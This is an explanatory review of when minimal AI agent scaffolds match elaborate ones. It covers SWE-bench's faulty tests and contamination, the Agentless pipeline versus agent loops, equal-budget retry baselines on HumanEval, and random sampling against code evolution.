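# When Simple AI Agent Scaffolds Match or Beat Elaborate Ones

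## What is a scaffold, and why expect a richer one to do better?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, such as by searching a folder of code, running a program, or filling in a web form. This software, called the scaffold, supplies the model's instructions and tools, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and sets the control flow, the rule for what happens next. Many papers from 2026 use the word "harness" instead.

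Scaffolds range from a short loop around a single tool to products with dozens of tools and several models working on one job. Larger scaffolds often get more out of the same model, as one would expect, but on several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) a small scaffold has matched or beaten a much larger one. This matters to anyone who wants to know the most a model can do, because a score always depends on both the model and the scaffold.

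### One bug report, two scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Any information the model uses that it didn't learn in training must fit in that window. A model can open a file only by writing a request that another program carries out.

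Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a bug reported as "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checked each new username against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches the end of the text but also the spot just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break was accepted. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in two places in one file.

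In an agent loop, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so the order of steps isn't fixed in advance. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a short instruction and a description of the tools, which might be a single tool that runs shell commands. The model might first write a command that searches the project for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model can then read the file, change the two lines and run a short script that tries a username with a line break. If the validator still accepts the username, the model can look again.

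The whole conversation goes back to the model at every turn, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call sends 100,000 tokens and the fifty calls together send about 2.55 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore sets generous limits for the runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page. Each task can use 2 million fresh tokens, plus 20 million that the provider has already processed and can read back from a cache.

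In a fixed pipeline, the program decides the order of the steps and the model only fills them in. For the same bug, the program might send the model a list of the project's files and ask which ones look relevant, then send those files and ask which lines to change, then ask for ten candidate patches, run some tests on each and submit the best. The model can't choose to look at another file first. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a matter of degree, where a system is more "agentic" the more the model, rather than a static program, drives the control flow.

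### The parts of a scaffold

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, with M the model and H the harness. They split H into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking the work. In practice a developer who wants to enrich a scaffold usually reaches for one of these:

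- Tools, the actions that the model can request, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web.
- Prompts, the standing instructions. Epoch AI's prompt for coding tasks covers the issue, the repository, the tools and the token budget, and warns the model not to modify the tests.
- Planning, a step in which the model writes out what it intends to do before it does it.
- Subagents, further runs of a model, each with its own context window, which take over part of the job and report back.
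- Memory handling, which covers what to do when the conversation threatens to outgrow the window: cut old output, summarise it, or keep notes in a file.
- Selection among several attempts. The scaffold produces more than one answer and picks between them by running tests, by taking a vote, or by asking a model to judge.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how real systems combine these parts, based on the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven of them use the plain loop described above, known as ReAct, as their main control structure. But 11 of the 13 combine it or another basic pattern with others, such as repairing a patch after a failed test, retrying from scratch, or searching a tree of alternatives. Rombaut counted seven strategies just for shortening the history. The sample covers only agents first released by March 2025 and excludes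 Claude Code and other products without published source, so it may well miss the most heavily engineered commercial scaffolds. Rombaut also chose not to measure performance, arguing that a score mixes the scaffold's contribution with the model's and with incidental settings such as cost caps.

### Four meanings of "simple"

A scaffold can be "simple" in that it has simple control flow, few tools or little code, or in that it uses little compute (the calculation a run requires, which users see as tokens, time and money). A scaffold that is simple in one of these ways may not be simple in the others.

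A scaffold can be simple in one respect and complex in another. Aider, one of the agents in Rombaut's sample, gives the model no tools to call because the user navigates the code. Yet it ranks the parts of a codebase with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used for web pages, and picks an editing format to suit each model. A fixed pipeline has about the simplest control flow possible, but it uses a lot of compute if it generates forty patches and tests them all.

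A scaffold with little code isn't necessarily cheap to run, either. mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately minimal agent loop whose only tool is a command line. In the *SWE-bench Verified* results table from Vals AI, a benchmarking company, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 512,000 tokens per task with this scaffold, while Gemini 3.8 Flash used 5.92 million, more than ten times as many. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any comparison of agents has to control for cost, because a model's output varies from call to call and simply calling it several times can raise accuracy.

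In the comparisons that follow, a minimal scaffold is an agent loop with one or very few tools, a short prompt and little or no memory management. An elaborate scaffold adds many components to that. Each score is for a configuration, which is one model in one scaffold with one group of settings and one budget. A configuration's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves.

### SWE-bench and its flaws

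The Django bug is a task in SWE-bench, the benchmark used in most of the evidence on coding scaffolds. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released it in 2023. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which Epoch AI labels Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should succeed once the bug is fixed. For the Django bug, such a test would submit a username with a trailing line break and check that it is rejected. Pass-to-Pass tests succeed both before and after a proper fix, and catch patches that break something else. The agent can't see either group, and its patch must pass every test in both to receive any credit.

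Running an agent on the full set is expensive, so most comparisons use a subset. The benchmark's developers selected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite to reduce this cost. In 2024, OpenAI worked with them to build SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with vague descriptions or tests that a correct fix could fail.

SWE-bench Verified has two leaderboards. One accepts any system. For the other, the maintainers run every model in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models and not their scaffolds.

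Most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short. Vals AI classes 455 of the 500 as fixes that take under an hour, and only three as taking more than four hours. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of components meant to keep an agent on track through days of work.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is that some of its tests are faulty. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, had at least six engineers review each, and found material faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests require details that are not specified in the issue. One imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. Other tests check for features that belong to different issues.

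The second reason is contamination. The models' training data included the tasks and their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the fix for the Django username task when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed similar recall on other tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10 percent, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

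Together, the two faults make today's top scores hard to trust. OpenAI's figure implies about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to pass even for the most capable model or human. Yet Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent, which leaves only 15 tasks unsolved. Unless someone has since repaired the tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but it seems more likely that it passed most of these tasks because it had memorized the published fixes. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

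A patch can also pass the tests without fixing the bug well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review patches that the automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They approved only 68 percent of the original human fixes when they saw them again. Even after METR corrected for that, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

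OpenAI had encouraged developers to move to the intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later found many faulty tasks there too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a review combining AI agents with a human researcher found 200 faulty tasks, while a parallel review by five developers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement and named no replacement. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

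Faulty tests and memorised fixes distort a comparison between scaffolds less than they distort a claim about how good a model is, because two scaffolds around the same model face the same tests and draw on the same memory. The remaining distortion makes a tie more likely. A model that already remembers the answer needs little help from its scaffold, and when only 15 tasks are left unsolved, a better scaffold has hardly any room to show an advantage. A tie on Verified among recent models is therefore weak evidence that two scaffolds are equally good.

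### The free-disposal argument

Part of the case for a richer scaffold is practical. Guo and colleagues point out that a model does not by itself determine what it observes, what it may do, where it keeps its results or how its mistakes are caught. A run can fail at any of these points, and a better component there might prevent the failure. They cite SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold whose redesigned commands raised SWE-bench scores with the same model. Epoch AI's scores also improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, but it changed the environments and token limits at the same time, so the scaffold's share of the gain is unclear.

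The other part is close to a proof. Economists speak of free disposal when the owner of an unwanted good can throw it away at no cost, so that having it never hurts. Apply this to an agent. Let A be a set of tools and B some additional tools. A policy π is a complete rule for choosing the next action, whatever has happened so far. Write Π(A) for all the policies that use only tools in A, and V(π) for the pass rate that a policy can expect. Every policy in Π(A) is also in Π(A ∪ B), as one of the policies that never touch B. Therefore:

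max V(π) over Π(A ∪ B) ≥ max V(π) over Π(A)

Giving an agent more tools can't lower its best possible performance, because the best policy for the smaller toolset is still available with the larger one. Suppose the agent on the Django bug gets a web browser as well as its command line. Under the best policy, it reads the Python documentation if that helps, and otherwise ignores the browser and fixes the bug as it would have before.

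The same argument applies to other components, since an agent can decline to call a subagent, disregard a plan, or submit the first of its several attempts. The inequality holds for any task and any score, provided that the old tools work as they did before and the new ones use none of the budget when they aren't called. It describes the best available policy, and how close a trained model comes to that policy is an empirical question. If the inequality also held for real agents, an evaluator could run only the richest scaffold and be sure that no smaller version of it would have scored higher.

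### No gain, a loss, or a poor bargain

Returns to scaffolding are monotonic if, with the model and budget fixed, adding a component never lowers the pass rate. Formally, s(C ∪ {x}) ≥ s(C) for every set of components C and every further component x, where s is the pass rate the agent actually achieves. Returns are non-monotonic if at least one addition lowers the pass rate, so a single soundly measured case is enough to establish non-monotonicity.

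A headline about simple agents matching complex ones can describe three different findings. Suppose a minimal scaffold solves 300 of the 500 tasks in Verified at 50 cents a task. If an elaborate scaffold built on top of it also solves 300, the additions gained nothing, which is still compatible with monotonic returns. If it solves 285, the additions lowered the score by three percentage points, and free disposal has failed for this agent. If it solves 310 at two dollars a task, the additions helped, but at four times the price. In that last case, a company choosing a product might sensibly keep the cheaper scaffold. Someone trying to find out the most the model can do would prefer the elaborate one, at least until they had tried spending the same two dollars on four attempts with the minimal scaffold and a way of choosing between them.

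Small gaps need careful interpretation in all three cases. Two percentage points is ten tasks on Verified and six on Lite. Rerunning the same configuration can shift the result by a few tasks either way, because a model's output varies from call to call.

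## How did a fixed pipeline beat autonomous coding agents in 2024?

In the first half of 2024, most developers competing on SWE-bench were building agents. Devin, a product marketed as an AI software engineer, had inspired more than a dozen systems that let the model choose each next step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign doubted that so much autonomy was necessary. In *Agentless*, they combined well-known techniques into a fixed pipeline that, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved more of SWE-bench Lite than any open-source agent on record. The lead was narrow, though, and several closed commercial systems scored higher.

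### How the pipeline works

Agentless went through several versions. The one from October 2024 would handle the Django username bug roughly like this:

1. The program prints the repository as an indented tree of folders and file names and sends it to the model with the bug report. The model names the files that look suspicious. A separate search adds files whose text resembles the report, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.
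2. The program cuts each file down to a skeleton, which has the headers of its classes and functions but not the code inside them. The model picks the ones worth a closer look. Here those should include the username validators.
3. The program sends the full code of those classes and functions, and the model names the exact places to edit. It does this four times, because its answers vary, and the program keeps the four answers apart.
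4. For each of the four answers, the program sends the code around those places and the model writes ten patches. A patch consists of the old text to find and the new text to put in its place, so the model never has to retype a whole file.
5. The model writes up to 40 test scripts that try to reproduce the bug. A good script for the Django bug would print "Issue reproduced" if the validator accepts a username with a trailing line break, and "Issue resolved" if it rejects one. The program runs the scripts on the unpatched code and throws out any that fail to show the bug.
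6. The program runs the project's existing tests on all forty patches and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It filters these again with the reproduction test. Then it strips out comments and differences in spacing, counts identical patches, and submits the most common one.

The model makes all the decisions about the code, such as which files are relevant and what the fix should be. The program determines everything else, including the number of patches and the rule for choosing among them. The model gets no feedback on whether a patch worked, so it can't revise one. It also can't return to the first step if it picked the wrong files.

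### The results on SWE-bench Lite

The first version, from July 2024, had no reproduction tests. It solved 82 of the 300 tasks in Lite (27.33 percent) at an average cost of $0.34 per task. Xia and colleagues compared it with the scores that other developers had reported for their own systems. These were the open-source agents:

| Scaffold | Model | Pass rate | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
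| Agentless | GPT-4o | 27.33% | $0.34 | 42,376 |
| Aider | GPT-4o and Claude 3 | 26.33% | not reported | not reported |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | 19.00% | $0.45 | 38,663 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.00% | $2.51 | 245,008 |
| OpenDevin | GPT-4o | 17.33% | not reported | not reported |
| OpenDevin | GPT-4 | 16.67% | not reported | not reported |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3 | 11.67% | $3.42 | 221,258 |

The October version solved 96 tasks (32.00 percent) at $0.70 each. The best open-source agent by then, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 92 with GPT-4o. OpenDevin solved 80 and SWE-agent 69, both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model from Anthropic. The final version of the paper, which appeared at the software engineering conference FSE in 2025, reports 98 solved tasks (32.67 percent) at $0.68 each.

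Agentless led its closest open-source rival by three tasks in July and by four in October. On SWE-bench Verified, the same two GPT-4o systems solved 194 and 192 of the 500 tasks. Gaps this small could easily come from chance. The gap between Agentless and SWE-agent is much too big for that. On Verified, with both using GPT-4o, Agentless solved 38.8 percent of the tasks and SWE-agent solved 23.2 percent, a difference of 78 tasks.

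Xia and colleagues classify AutoCodeRover-v2 as an agent, and it did about as well as their pipeline, Agentless. One agent using GPT-4o also beat another using the same model by almost as much as Agentless did, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to what controls the order of the steps.

Agentless's win in the July table doesn't seem to come from a better model, although the systems in it ran on different models. OpenDevin solved only two more tasks with GPT-4o than with GPT-4, and in the October figures SWE-agent solved only one more. SWE-agent gained more from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but still solved 27 fewer tasks than the October version of Agentless.

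The choice of model distorts the cost comparison, because GPT-4 cost more per token than GPT-4o. In July, AutoCodeRover cost more than Agentless even though it used fewer tokens. Agentless was cheaper than SWE-agent and also used fewer tokens, since SWE-agent with GPT-4 used nearly six times as many.

Four closed systems did score higher than Agentless in July, led by Alibaba's Lingma Agent at 33.00 percent. Another of the four, CodeR, a multi-agent system using the older GPT-4, solved three more tasks than Agentless but used nearly eight times as many tokens. By October, eight closed systems were ahead. The best, CodeStory Aide, reached 43.00 percent with a mixture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

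The claim that a fixed pipeline beat the agents of 2024 holds only for open-source agents. The strongest counterexample is probably MentatBot, which used GPT-4o and solved 114 tasks, 18 more than Agentless solved with the same model. Most developers of the higher-scoring systems published neither the source code nor a record of the steps their agents took, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores came from clever control, many attempts, or something else.

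Lite may also have suited a pipeline. Every task has a reference fix that changes a single file, and about half of the bug reports already identify that file. This helps a system that has to narrow down the location and can't revise its choice later. Xia and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the report reveals about the location. Agentless roughly matched the closed agents when the report contained some clue, but the closed agents did better when there was none, which Xia and colleagues attributed to the agents' ability to search the code.

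The single-file rule can't fully explain the result, because Verified draws on the full benchmark, which doesn't have that rule, and Agentless tied for the best open-source GPT-4o result there too. Faulty tasks don't explain it either. Xia and colleagues removed 51 tasks from Lite because the report contained the exact patch, pointed to a wrong solution, or left out essential information. On the remaining 249, Agentless solved 33.73 percent and AutoCodeRover-v2 31.73 percent, about the same gap as before.

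### Where the fixes came from

Simplicity alone doesn't explain Agentless's success, because an even simpler pipeline did poorly. That pipeline, released with SWE-bench, finds the files that share the most keywords with the bug report, pastes them into the prompt and asks for a patch. With GPT-4 it solved 2.7 percent of SWE-bench Lite, while CodeR solved 28.3 percent with GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites this gap as a warning that a model's score depends heavily on its scaffold.

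A natural suspicion is that it won by getting dozens of attempts at each bug. The July version wrote 42 patches per task, and Xia and colleagues tested what happened with fewer parts:

- With only one patch and no selection, the pipeline solved 70 tasks at $0.11 each.
- With 42 patches and a majority vote, it solved 78 at $0.34.
- With the project's existing tests as a filter before the vote, it solved 82, still at $0.34.

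Agentless solved 82 tasks, while OpenDevin solved 52 with the same model. Agentless solved 70 when it generated only one patch per task, so repeated sampling and selection added 12 tasks to its lead. The larger share of the lead, 18 tasks, therefore came from how the pipeline found the right code and presented it to the model.

The October version of Agentless solved 77 tasks with a majority vote alone and 81 with the existing tests as a filter. Without its reproduction tests, it therefore did no better than the July version, even though it had a new way of searching for files. Adding the reproduction tests brought it to 96 tasks. They cost about $0.25 per task, more than a third of the total cost. Agentless improved between July and October by becoming more elaborate, despite its reputation as a case for keeping things simple.

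The reproduction tests were far from reliable. When the model wrote only one script per task, just 100 of the 300 tasks had a script that showed any bug, and the final score was 90. With 40 scripts per task, more tasks had a usable script and the score rose to 96. But beyond about five scripts per task, the number of tests that also passed with the developers' own fix grew little, so many of the extra tests would have rejected a correct patch.

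The pipeline solved 80 tasks with four patches per task, and adding more patches helped until there were around 40. Xia and colleagues attribute the plateau to the voting rule, because a correct patch that appears late can't outvote a wrong one that the model has already written many times. At least one patch was correct in 126 tasks (42.0 percent), so perfect selection would have solved 30 more tasks with the same patches.

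In some of the localization experiments, giving the model more information made the results worse. When the program sent skeletons of the suspicious files, the model's choices still included the right code in 58.33 percent of tasks, at a cost of 2 cents. When it sent the complete files, the figure fell to 53.67 percent and the cost rose to 15 cents. Going straight from files to edit locations also did worse, with 47.00 percent against 50.67 percent when the skeleton step was included. Xia and colleagues think the long input confused the model.

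Similarly, when the four lists of edit locations were merged into one, the merged list covered the right place in 56.33 percent of tasks, compared with about 49 percent for each list alone. But it led to only 85 fixes, compared with 96 when the lists were kept separate. Combining methods did help with file search. The model's own choices included the right file in 78.7 percent of tasks, the embedding search in 67.7 percent, and the two together in 81.7 percent.

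Most of these differences are only a few tasks, and the final settings are the ones that did best on the same 300 tasks, so the score of 96 may be slightly too high. The 15-task gain from reproduction tests is the most reliable result among the selection experiments.

### Why did the agents do worse?

Xia and colleagues blame three weaknesses in the agents of the time. First, tools were hard to use. An agent had to phrase every request in a format the scaffold understood, and a badly designed or badly used tool wasted turns and money. Second, agents made poor decisions over long runs. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, with many possible actions at each, and easily drifted into useless exploration. Third, agents were weak at correcting themselves. Models tended to accept whatever feedback they got, even when it was wrong or irrelevant, so one bad step could spoil everything after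 it.

All three explanations are plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests them separately. Agentless removes the tools, the long runs and the need for self-correction all at once, and it also adds repeated sampling. A fair test would change one of these at a time.

There is some indirect evidence. Poor tools can't be the full explanation, because SWE-agent already had its redesigned commands when Agentless beat it.

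Some bug reports in SWE-bench Lite include a code example that triggers the bug, which should make the task easier. Most earlier systems did worse on these tasks than their own average, even though many agents start by trying to reproduce the bug. Agentless did well on them, and so did MentatBot, which also has a separate step for writing tests. One possible reason is that a bad test does less damage in a pipeline. In Agentless, it can only lead the program to choose the wrong patch from an existing set, while an agent that relies on a bad test may write the wrong patch.

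This protection limits the pipeline's ability to recover from mistakes. Guo and colleagues point out that workflows of this general kind, which only prepare the model's input, have no built-in way to notice a mistake or correct it. Agentless does check its patches at the end, but it can use the results only to choose among them. In October the right file was missing from its list in about 55 of the 300 tasks, and in those cases all forty patches were probably useless. An agent that opened the wrong file could open another one, but the models available in mid-2024 don't seem to have used that freedom well enough for it to help much.

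### Agent loops with a better model

OpenAI soon began using Agentless. When it released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it tested GPT-4o in several open-source scaffolds, and Agentless scored highest, at 33.2 percent. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, with default or documented settings. Two months later, Xia and colleagues reported 38.8 percent with the same model and a newer version of Agentless. OpenAI had chosen Agentless again in September, when it presented its first o1 models, which reason at length before they answer.

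Anthropic took the opposite approach when it tested its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, on SWE-bench Verified. Its scaffold was meant to leave as much control as possible to the model. It had a short prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model worked until it ended the run or filled its 200,000-token context window. It solved 49.0 percent of the tasks, compared with the previous best of 45 percent.

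The control flow was simple, but Anthropic put a lot of work into the tools. Its developers looked for ways a model might misuse the tools and changed the tools to prevent them. Models sometimes lost track of their location after moving to another folder, so the edit tool accepts only full file paths. To change a file, the model supplies the old text and the new text, much as in Agentless, and the edit fails unless the old text occurs exactly once. The runs could also be expensive. Anthropic's worked example took 12 steps, but many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

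Anthropic noticed that the upgraded model corrected itself more often than older ones and tried several solutions, whereas an older model might repeat the same mistake. Xia and colleagues had found roughly these abilities missing a few months earlier.

The scores also suggest that most of the improvement came from the model. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 33.4 percent on Verified, and Anthropic used the two-tool loop for all the models it compared. SWE-agent had reached 33.6 percent with what appears to be the same earlier model. If so, the two-tool loop was no better than SWE-agent for the old model, and the gain of 15.6 percentage points came from the new one. The gap between SWE-agent and Agentless with GPT-4o also happened to be 15.6 points, so in 2024 a change of scaffold could raise the score as much as a new version of the model.

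A fair comparison of the two designs requires the same model in both. In December 2024 the Agentless team added support for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its project page, OpenAutoCoder's *Agentless* (2024), lists 50.8 percent on Verified and 40.7 percent on Lite. Agentless solved nine more tasks on Verified than Anthropic's own agent loop, but another agent loop had already done slightly better than both. Neubig and Wang's *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* reports 53 percent on Verified and 41.7 percent on Lite with the upgraded Claude. In July, OpenHands, then called OpenDevin, had trailed Agentless by ten percentage points on Lite.

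The systems' own developers reported all of these figures, and the gap on Lite is only three tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pipeline and the best agent loop were close to equal. The agents had mainly closed a wide gap, and most of that improvement seems to have come from the better model. Agents later took the open-source lead on Lite too, and in March 2025 SWE-bench's maintainers named SWE-agent 1.0 the new leader.

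Agent loops didn't suit every model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claimed nearly 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified for o1 with Agentless, while the researcher Alejandro Cuadron measured only about 30 percent for o1 in OpenHands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, scored about two points higher in OpenHands than in Agentless.

These numbers need some caution because different people ran the two o1 tests with different settings. OpenAI's own results for o1 also vary. The system card it published in December 2024 gives 40.9 percent for o1 and 41.3 percent for the earlier o1-preview, with five tries to produce a valid patch and a score averaged over the valid ones. Even compared with 40.9 percent, o1 scored about 11 points lower in the agent loop. The best scaffold therefore seems to depend on the model. Agentless gives the model a series of narrow questions to answer one at a time. This may have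 suited a model trained to reason at length about a single question better than one that was good at recovering from its own mistakes.

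## Do complex agents still win when simple ones get the same budget?

An elaborate agent may call its model dozens of times on one task. If it scores higher than a single call to the same model, the gain may come from the planning or debugging in its scaffold, or from the extra calls. To find out, a researcher has to let the simple system make more calls too. Agentless solved 12 more tasks with repeated sampling and selection, which suggests that extra calls can have a large effect.

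### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The program keeps asking until one succeeds or k attempts have failed. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.6 and k = 3, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Three attempts therefore raise the success rate from 60 to 93.6 percent without any planning, memory or new tools. A developer whose agent makes three calls could report a gain of more than 33 points over a single call even if the agent does nothing more useful than retry.

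The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true. A model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again, and some tasks are harder than others. If a model solves half of a benchmark's tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, its average is still 60 percent, but three attempts raise it only to 82.8 percent. If the model always solves 60 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying does not raise the average.

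The formula also requires a reliable test of success. If half of the wrong answers pass the test, each attempt has a 60 percent chance of giving a correct answer, a 20 percent chance of giving a wrong answer that the program accepts, and a 20 percent chance of failing the test. Three attempts bring the success rate to 0.6 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 74.4 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above 75 percent. Without a test, the program needs another way to choose an answer, such as a majority vote. With three attempts and only two possible answers, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

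When a good test exists, retrying can greatly increase the share of problems a system solves. *AI Agents That Matter* cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

### Retrying on HumanEval

Kapoor and colleagues tested this by rerunning three published agents on HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent may run, while separate tests decide the score. One agent, LDB, has a model debug any code that fails an example test. Another, LATS, explores a tree of alternative solutions. The third, Reflexion, asks the model to reflect on why its code failed before it writes a new version.

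They compared these agents with three baselines that have almost no structure:

- Retry sends the same prompt up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero. The output still varies a little.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and 0.5 for the last two.
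- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails, ending with GPT-4.

Kapoor and colleagues ran every system five times. The costs below are for all 164 problems.

| System | Mean accuracy | Range over five runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
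| LDB (GPT-4, debugging by GPT-3.5) | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |

Warming did as well as the best agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and 70 times as much as a single call to GPT-4, but was no more accurate. If anything, the comparison favored LDB, because it ran LDB with GPT-4 as the debugger, which LDB's developers had not tried. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its proposed agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval.

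Retrying added only 2.4 points, much less than the formula predicts. Five independent attempts, each with an 89.6 percent chance of success, would solve nearly every problem if the test were perfect. But at temperature zero the attempts are nearly identical, and the example tests miss some errors. Kapoor and colleagues attribute escalation's low score to those tests, because a cheap model's wrong answer sometimes passes them and the problem never reaches GPT-4.

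They repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in case the newer ones had seen more of HumanEval in training. Warming scored 90.6 percent and LDB 91.2 percent, again with overlapping ranges. LATS cost $360. Reflexion, an elaborate agent, scored 80.2 percent, while a single call to GPT-4 averaged 86.5 percent. Even Reflexion's best run scored below GPT-4's worst, although the two also used different prompts.

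HumanEval is a poor guide to what agents can do now, though comparing agents at the same budget is still a useful method. The benchmark's functions are short, and GPT-4 alone solved all but about 17 problems, which left little room for planning and debugging to help. The 2025 journal version of *AI Agents That Matter* says such methods may help on harder tasks like those in SWE-bench. It also notes that o1 beat GPT-4o at equal inference compute, even when GPT-4o used retries and reflection, so retrying can't replace every kind of improvement.

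### The accuracy–cost frontier

Kapoor and colleagues compare systems with different budgets by plotting each one's accuracy against its cost. A system is on the frontier if no other system is significantly better on both measures. LATS is far from the frontier because warming is both cheaper and more accurate.

A developer can also combine two systems, for example by randomly sending 76 percent of problems to warming and the other 24 percent to escalation. This costs about $1.93 for the whole benchmark, the same as one call to GPT-4 per problem, but the expected accuracy is 91.2 percent instead of 89.6. A single call to GPT-4 is therefore not on the frontier, even though no single system in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. A new agent improves on the existing ones only if it is more accurate than a random mix of them at the same cost.

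A comparison that leaves out the cost of designing a scaffold favours whichever scaffold took more tuning. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both short and accurate. This cut the running cost by 53 percent with GPT-3.5 and 41 percent with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. But the search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered only after about 1,350 questions.

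### Random sampling against code evolution

The same question came up with code evolution, a more recent family of elaborate scaffolds. A code-evolution system keeps a collection of programs, shows some to a model, asks it for improved or combined versions, scores the results and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical bounds. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same type.

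*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compared code evolution systems with two baselines. Random sampling sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, picks a few at random from those that ran, and includes them in the prompt for the next batch. Neither baseline favours better programs when building a prompt, as most systems described as "evolutionary" do.

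They used three domains and fixed a different resource in each. In the first, each method had $20 per problem to improve the bounds in nine mathematical problems. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve had about the same average rank (1.83 and 1.89), and random sampling was slightly behind at 2.28. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because it was expensive.

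*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, found that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine. For the later comparison, the researchers tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with its defaults. The tuning may explain why the baseline's lead shrank, and it shows that an equal budget isn't enough for a fair comparison if only one side gets a sensible setup.

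Prompts cause a similar problem. When Gideoni and colleagues gave both baselines the expert prompt written for ShinkaEvolve, the baselines packed the circles worse than with no expert advice. The researchers suspect that the prompt's warnings cover errors typical of ShinkaEvolve rather than those the baselines make.

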